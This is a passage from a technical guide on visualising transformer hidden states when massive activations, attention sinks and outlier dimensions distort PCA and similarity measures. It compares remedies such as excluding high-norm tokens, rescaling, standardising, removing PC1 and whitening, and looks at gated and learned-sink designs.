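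Rules based on activations can go wrong as well. Yoo and colleagues compared two of them on Qwen2.5-Omni. One is the 2024 criterion for massive activations, which typically picked out one token per layer. The other comes from research on models that process images. It considers only a few coordinates known to be large in sinks, and flags a token if one of them satisfies

|x_d| / √(‖x‖²/n) ≥ 20,

where n is the number of coordinates. In the deeper layers, this rule flagged most of the tokens. Among them were tokens for a helicopter in the video, even though the question was whether a helicopter was visible.

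The formula shows why the second rule is unsuitable for plots. Qwen2.5-Omni has 3,584 coordinates, so a token qualifies if a single coordinate accounts for at least 400/3,584, or about 11 percent, of its squared length. A short vector can qualify as easily as a long one. The coordinates involved are also outlier dimensions, which are large for many ordinary tokens. A researcher who used this rule would delete most of the text and might keep a long vector whose length comes from other coordinates.

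Wong and colleagues use direction instead, flagging any token whose hidden state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the BOS token at the same layer. This finds secondary sinks wherever they occur. The rule relies on the BOS token having a high norm at that layer, which it lacks before the massive activations appear and after a late layer cancels them. For a plot, it is best to combine the rule with a check on the token's norm.

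### Showing the tokens left out of the fit

A researcher doesn't have to choose between letting high-norm tokens determine the axes and hiding them. PCA can compute the mean m and the axes a₁ and a₂ from the content tokens alone, and then place any other token x at

(a₁ · (x − m), a₂ · (x − m)).

The excluded tokens don't affect the axes but still appear in the plot. If they land far outside the content tokens, the plotting program should set the plot's limits from the content tokens and mark the excluded tokens at the edge.

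Excluded tokens can also land in the middle of the plot. In the earlier example with five points, the axes fitted to the four close points put the outlier at (25, −17) at 0 on PC1 and 28.3 on PC2, so a plot of PC1 alone would show it at the centre of the other points. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so an outlier can lie at right angles to both plotted axes and appear in the centre of the content tokens. Excluded tokens therefore need their own symbol, and the caption should give their distance from the plane of the plot.

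Tokens left out of a PCA fit can safely be projected onto its axes afterwards, because the axes are fixed directions. Other models fitted without high-norm tokens may fail when applied to those tokens. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders with and without vectors more than ten times the median length. They measured the reconstruction error outside PC1 on tokens below that cutoff, and then the language model's prediction loss when it ran on reconstructions of all tokens.

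| Model | Error on remaining tokens, trained on all | Same, trained without long vectors | Loss, trained on all | Loss, trained without long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 2.50 | 2.87 |

For three of the models, leaving the long vectors out of the training data made the autoencoder very slightly better on the remaining tokens. But the language model's predictions became clearly worse, because the autoencoder could not reconstruct the kind of vectors it had never been trained on. In Qwen, the error on the remaining tokens rose too.

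### What to report

Readers need to know which tokens are in a plot to judge it. A paper should state whether the software added a BOS token, how long the texts were, where they were cut and which side was padded. Without these details, readers can't tell what a deleted "first token" was.

The rule for deletion needs the same precision. For a length cutoff, researchers should state the multiple, the layer at which it applies and whether they measured length before or after subtracting the mean. Qwen Scope filtered out vectors of extreme length for its autoencoders but did not specify a cutoff, so Delisle and Tan had to guess at three.

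Reporting the number of deleted tokens and the most common ones takes little space and helps readers catch mistakes, such as a rule that removes half the text. The PC1 share before and after deletion shows how much difference the deletion made. For one of the Llama results above, a sufficient note might read: "Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer; 128 Wikipedia passages, cut at 128 tokens; BOS token added, its row deleted before centring; 128 of 10,015 tokens deleted; PC1 share 96.6 percent before and 2.9 percent after."

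## Rescaling vectors, removing a direction, and models without the outliers

Dropping high-norm tokens leaves the other vectors unchanged but requires a rule for choosing which tokens to drop. Researchers can instead keep every token and transform all the vectors. They can divide each vector by its length, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, remove the direction of the first principal component, or whiten the data, which gives every direction the same variance. Each method corrects one kind of distortion but loses something. Activations from some recent models need less correction because the models' design reduces massive activations, though large values often remain in another form.

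### Dividing each vector by its length

Unit-norm scaling replaces each hidden state h with h/‖h‖, which keeps only its direction. One extreme token can then add very little variance. As before, a fraction f of tokens at a distance D from the content mean adds f(1 − f)D² to the variance. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so D² cannot exceed 4. One token in 128 therefore adds at most about 4/128, or 3 percent of the mean squared length, which is now exactly 1.

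That limit doesn't guarantee that the first token has a small share of the centred variance. If the content tokens have an average cosine similarity of c, their mean has a squared length of about c, so their variance is about 1 − c. A first token at right angles to that mean has D² = 1 + c. The table gives the first token's share of the variance in 128-token texts.

| Average cosine similarity c | Content variance | Share due to the first token |
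|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 61% |

Unit-norm scaling therefore works well when the content tokens' vectors point in many directions. When they all lie in a narrow cone, one token outside it can still determine PC1.

The order of centring and scaling also matters. As in Eliasof's comparison, centring first leaves a trace of the outliers in every content vector. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the outliers move the mean by about 4.1 typical distances, this trace would make up about 94 percent of each content vector's squared length. In a PCA of the scaled vectors, the high-norm tokens would still account for about 57 percent of the variance.

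This may explain a result from Delisle and Tan, who centred and scaled hidden states before training sparse autoencoders on them. They also subtracted each vector's average coordinate. The reconstruction error outside PC1 hardly changed in GPT-2, where the mean moves by only about 0.7 typical distances, but it rose from 32 to 47 percent in Qwen.

Statisticians know a more careful version of unit-norm scaling as spherical PCA. Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023), in *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis*, trace it to two independent papers from 1999. The method takes the eigenvectors of

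(1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ/‖xᵢ − m‖²,

where m is a centre that outliers can hardly move. *RobPy* (2024), which describes a software package for such methods, suggests the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In the earlier example with one vector of length 1,000 and 127 of length 10, all at right angles, the outlier moves the mean by 7.8 but the spatial median by only about 0.08.

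Spherical PCA has a breakdown value of about one half, compared with 1/n for ordinary PCA. For data with an elliptical shape, it recovers the same axes as ordinary PCA, in the same order. The eigenvalues change, however (*A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix*, 2018), so a PC1 share computed after scaling is not a share of the original variance.

Scaling can also give tiny differences too much weight. *Robust Orthogonal Complement Principal Component Analysis* (2014) notes that just two points very close to the centre can turn the first axis of spherical PCA. For example, if a dataset has two points at (±10, 0) and four at (0, ±0.1) and (0, ±0.2), almost all its variance is horizontal. After scaling, all six points are the same distance from the centre, and the four on the vertical axis make it PC1. Hidden states close to the centre can have the same effect, even if their directions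 are mostly noise.

Leyder and colleagues study a gentler option, winsorizing the lengths. This leaves the half of the points nearest the centre unchanged and pulls every other point in to the median distance. It preserves some differences in length, but a token at 30 times the typical distance from the centre still can't dominate.

For many questions, losing the lengths does little harm, because the next block normalises its input. But length affects how far later layers can turn a token's vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 1,000 by only about 0.6 degrees. Unit-norm plots, including some by Ning and colleagues, can't show this difference.

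RMSNorm performs the same scaling, up to a constant, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Plotting the output of the next block's normalisation step, including those factors, shows what that block receives.

### Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation

Unit-norm scaling can't help when the same coordinate is large in every vector. Suppose one coordinate is always 100 and the other 767 are random with a typical size of 1. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine similarity of 10,000/10,767, or about 0.93. Scaling them to length one doesn't change this similarity, because cosine similarity already ignores length.

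Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, documented this problem in four models with 768-coordinate vectors. They took 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and split each pair's cosine similarity into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). To see which coordinates made the similarities vary, they also removed the coordinate with the largest average term and measured how well the new similarities predicted the old ones.

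| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from one coordinate | Variation still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |

In GPT-2, the last figure is 82 percent after removing one coordinate and 23 percent after removing three. Yet setting these coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Cosine similarity in those layers therefore mostly measured coordinates that the models hardly used.

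Their remedy was to standardise each coordinate,

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over all tokens. After this step, the similarities agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σᵢ did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a lot between tokens.

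Some of these outlier dimensions overlap with massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions respond strongly to position 0 and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other tokens.

Standardising also limits the effect of massive activations. Among 128 values, one extreme value can be at most about 11 standard deviations from the mean, however large it is. If the first token has four massive coordinates out of 4,096, these four have a combined variance of 4 after standardising, or 0.1 percent of the total. The other tokens' values in those coordinates become almost identical, but losing four coordinates out of 4,096 usually matters little.

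The larger drawback is that every coordinate now has equal weight, so one that varied by 0.01, perhaps only from noise, counts as much as one that varied by 10.

We can also compare the order of the coordinates instead of their values. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996. If we replace each value with its rank within its vector, the correlation between the ranks is 0.2, because the 100 counts only as the largest of four values.

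*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures, using 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In nine models, which Parupudi calls "crowded", a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance. For these models, comparing ranks instead of using cosine similarity raised the average correlation with the datasets' labels by 0.053, from a low 0.324. For the other ten, even the best alternative improved on cosine similarity by only 0.001.

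The average gain across all models was 0.026 with or without unit-norm scaling, which confirms that vector length was not the problem. These results are for whole-sentence vectors, so they only indirectly support using rank-based distances in t-SNE or UMAP plots of tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that ranks improved on plain cosine similarity in all layers, though often by less than standardising did.

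### Removing the first component

If one direction is the problem, researchers can subtract it. With v as the PC1 direction and x as a centred hidden state, the new vector is

x − (v · x)v.

Running PCA again after removing PC1 gives the old PC2 and PC3 as the first two axes, so the new plot is the same as plotting PC2 against PC3. Removing PC1 does change the results of t-SNE, UMAP and similarity scores, which use all the dimensions.

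Removing the direction leaves the high-norm tokens in the data, and they may remain somewhat unusual. In LLaMA2-7B, the average angle between their vectors is 3.1 degrees, so each is about 2.2 degrees from their common direction. After that direction is removed, a vector of length 932 still has a length of about 36, compared with about 13 for a vector with the median magnitude in every coordinate. The figure of 36 is probably too high for a plot of one layer, because the 3.1 degrees come from vectors of all layers together.

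How much content is lost by removing PC1 depends on the angle between PC1 and the differences of interest. If the line between two topics is at right angles to PC1, the distance between them doesn't change. At 60 degrees, the squared distance shrinks by a quarter.

Delisle and Tan provide good evidence that PC1 carries little content when high-norm tokens dominate it. They removed PC1 before training sparse autoencoders and added it back to the reconstructed vectors before passing them to the language model. The reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models. When they classified texts using the 20 most informative autoencoder features, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

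Removing one direction was also enough in Pythia-160M. Delisle and Tan checked how many of an autoencoder's 50 most important features reappeared when they trained it again from a different random start. The share rose from 4 to 86 percent after they removed PC1, and removing up to 50 components gave similar values, between 74 and 90 percent.

Removing PC1 has no such benefit where it isn't an outlier direction. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1's share is low, 96 percent of the important features reappeared when PC1 was kept and 92 percent when it was removed.

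Parupudi found a similar contrast after removing the ten leading components. In the crowded models, the correlation between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other models it fell by 0.014, because their leading components carried useful information. Removing ten random directions instead had little effect on the crowded models, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer dimensions.

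Researchers can tell which case applies by fitting PCA with and without the high-norm tokens, as described earlier. They can also plot each token's PC1 coordinate separately, so that readers can still see what was removed.

### Whitening

Whitening extends the same idea to every component. It divides each token's coordinate on component j by the standard deviation along that component, √λⱼ, so that every direction has variance 1.

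Whitening is useless before a PCA plot because it gives every direction the same variance, which makes the choice of axes arbitrary. It can help only with methods based on distances or angles.

Dividing each direction by its standard deviation can magnify noise. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 100 times larger, while one with a standard deviation of 10 becomes ten times smaller. If the first contains only rounding errors and the second separates two topics, they contribute equally, on average, to the squared distances between vectors after rescaling.

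When there are fewer tokens than coordinates, full whitening can erase all differences in distance between tokens. The centred vectors of a single 128-token text span at most 127 directions. If they span all 127, full whitening within that space places every pair of tokens the same distance apart, about 15.9. A t-SNE or UMAP plot of the result would show only the method's random choices.

To limit these effects, researchers usually add a small constant ε and divide by √(λⱼ + ε). Delisle and Tan set ε to 0.0001 times λ₁. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the variance of PC1 is so large that this constant exceeds the variance of most other directions. A direction with 3 percent of the variance outside PC1 would end up with a variance of about 0.28 instead of 1, and weaker directions would end up with even less. The rescaling therefore mainly shrinks PC1 in this model, which probably explains why it reduced the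 error outside PC1 by 39 percent, close to the 38 percent reduction from removing PC1 at the same budget. The rescaling also raised the total error to 2.4 times the usual level.

### Models that need fewer massive activations

Some newer designs give attention heads another way to do nothing, which reduces the need for a sink. In gated attention, a head's output Y is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1:

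Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where X is the current token's normalised hidden state, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. A gate near zero silences the head for that token, whatever its attention weights are.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested several positions for the gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

| Design | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
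|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

Adding a gate to each attention head's output removes most of the attention sinks and massive activations, and also improves prediction. Gating the value vectors instead greatly reduces massive activations but leaves a strong sink, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

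*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar reduction with gating for Pythia-410M, from a maximum of 17,536 at the first token to 378. Even 378 may be large compared with the other coordinates, so a gated model's vector lengths are still worth checking.

OpenAI's open models use a learned sink instead. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of its attention weights. If we call it b, the weight on token j becomes

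exp(sⱼ)/(exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ)),

where sⱼ is the raw attention score. With b = 1 and 51 tokens that each score −4, the tokens together receive 26 percent of the weight, and the other 74 percent goes to no token at all. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

Researchers disagree about whether the learned sink removes the outliers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens in gpt-oss. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did see attention to the first token in gpt-oss-20b, rising and falling from layer to layer. They suspect that the model still uses massive activations because its learned sink has no value vector and so can't supply a constant output.

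Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. The attention layers in gpt-oss alternate between a window of 128 tokens and the full text, so many tokens can attend to position 0 only in every other layer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make attention to position 0 look weaker. But averaging would not make very large activations disappear, so the question is open. Anyone plotting gpt-oss should measure vector length by position at each layer.

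Other new designs can make outliers worse. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that replace the running sum of layer outputs with a learned weighted mixture. In a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28. Both values are far below the massive activations in other Llama models, so the measurements may not be comparable with those.

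### Residual sinks

Models without massive activations can still have outlier dimensions. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a few fixed coordinates that are large in nearly all tokens in gpt-oss and in Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention. They call these coordinates "residual sinks". The largest activation in Qwen3-Next is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and is also a residual sink at most other tokens.

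They argue that a large coordinate controls the scale of the others after normalization. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1. RMSNorm shrinks the small coordinates to 0.54, whereas without the large one they would stay at 1. The large coordinate becomes 54, but the learned factor for such a coordinate can be as low as 0.006, which reduces it to about 0.3. The next block then receives the ordinary coordinates at about half their size and almost nothing of the outlier.

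To test this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters and gave some of them explicit ways to rescale their vectors.

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, with learned factors before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, with a gate after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

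Suppressing the large values without a substitute was harmful. In the model with ordinary attention, capping activations at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. Replacing the normalisation with DynamicTanh raised the loss by 0.259. However, the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues predicted equally well with DynamicTanh, so the harm may depend on how the model was built and trained.

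With residual sinks, the data has one coordinate that is extreme across tokens instead of a few extreme tokens. Suppose vectors have 2,880 coordinates, as in gpt-oss, and one coordinate averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, while the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 94 percent of the total squared length before centring and 46 percent of the variance after centring. The plot would have no isolated first token, but its first axis would show little except that coordinate.

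Dropping tokens can't solve this, because nearly all of them have the large value in this coordinate. After unit-norm scaling, two typical tokens still have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Standardising reduces the coordinate's share of the variance to 1 in 2,880. Using the output of the next normalisation step is also a good choice, if that output includes the learned factors.

### A comparison with image models

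In image models, the outliers can move to separate tokens. DINOv2 cuts an image into patches and processes each as a token. Some background patches develop very long vectors, and the model seems to use these patches for intermediate results. Extra tokens with no image content, called registers, can take over this role.

Delisle and Tan measured the vectors of image patches after layer 8, leaving out the registers.

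| Version of DINOv2 | PC1 share | Longest vector, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57 |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Register added later, taking over 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| Register added later, taking over 2 neurons | 75.7% | 19 |

Redirecting 50 neurons to the new token matches the result of training a model with registers, without any retraining. The fall from 96 to 4 percent resembles the one that deleting the BOS row causes in Llama-3.1-8B. In both cases, a token without content holds the extreme values, and the plot leaves that token out. Redirecting only two neurons leaves many long vectors among the patches, much as deleting position 0 leaves many among the later tokens of Qwen-2.5-7B.

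### Matching the remedy to the question

| Question | Suitable treatment | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| How do content tokens differ in direction and length? | Fit PCA without high-norm tokens | Their influence on the axes |
| How do all tokens differ in direction? | Scale to length one, then centre | Differences in length |
| What does the next block receive? | Plot the output of its normalisation step | Differences in length |
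| Which tokens are similar when a few coordinates are large in all of them? | Standardise each coordinate, or compare ranks | The relative size of coordinates |
| What varies apart from the outlier direction? | Remove PC1 and report it separately | Any content along PC1 |
| Which tokens are close when all directions count equally? | Whiten with a small constant, using far more tokens than coordinates | The relative size of directions |
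| Where are the long vectors, and how do they change between layers? | Neither exclude nor rescale; plot lengths on a logarithmic scale | Detail among the content tokens |
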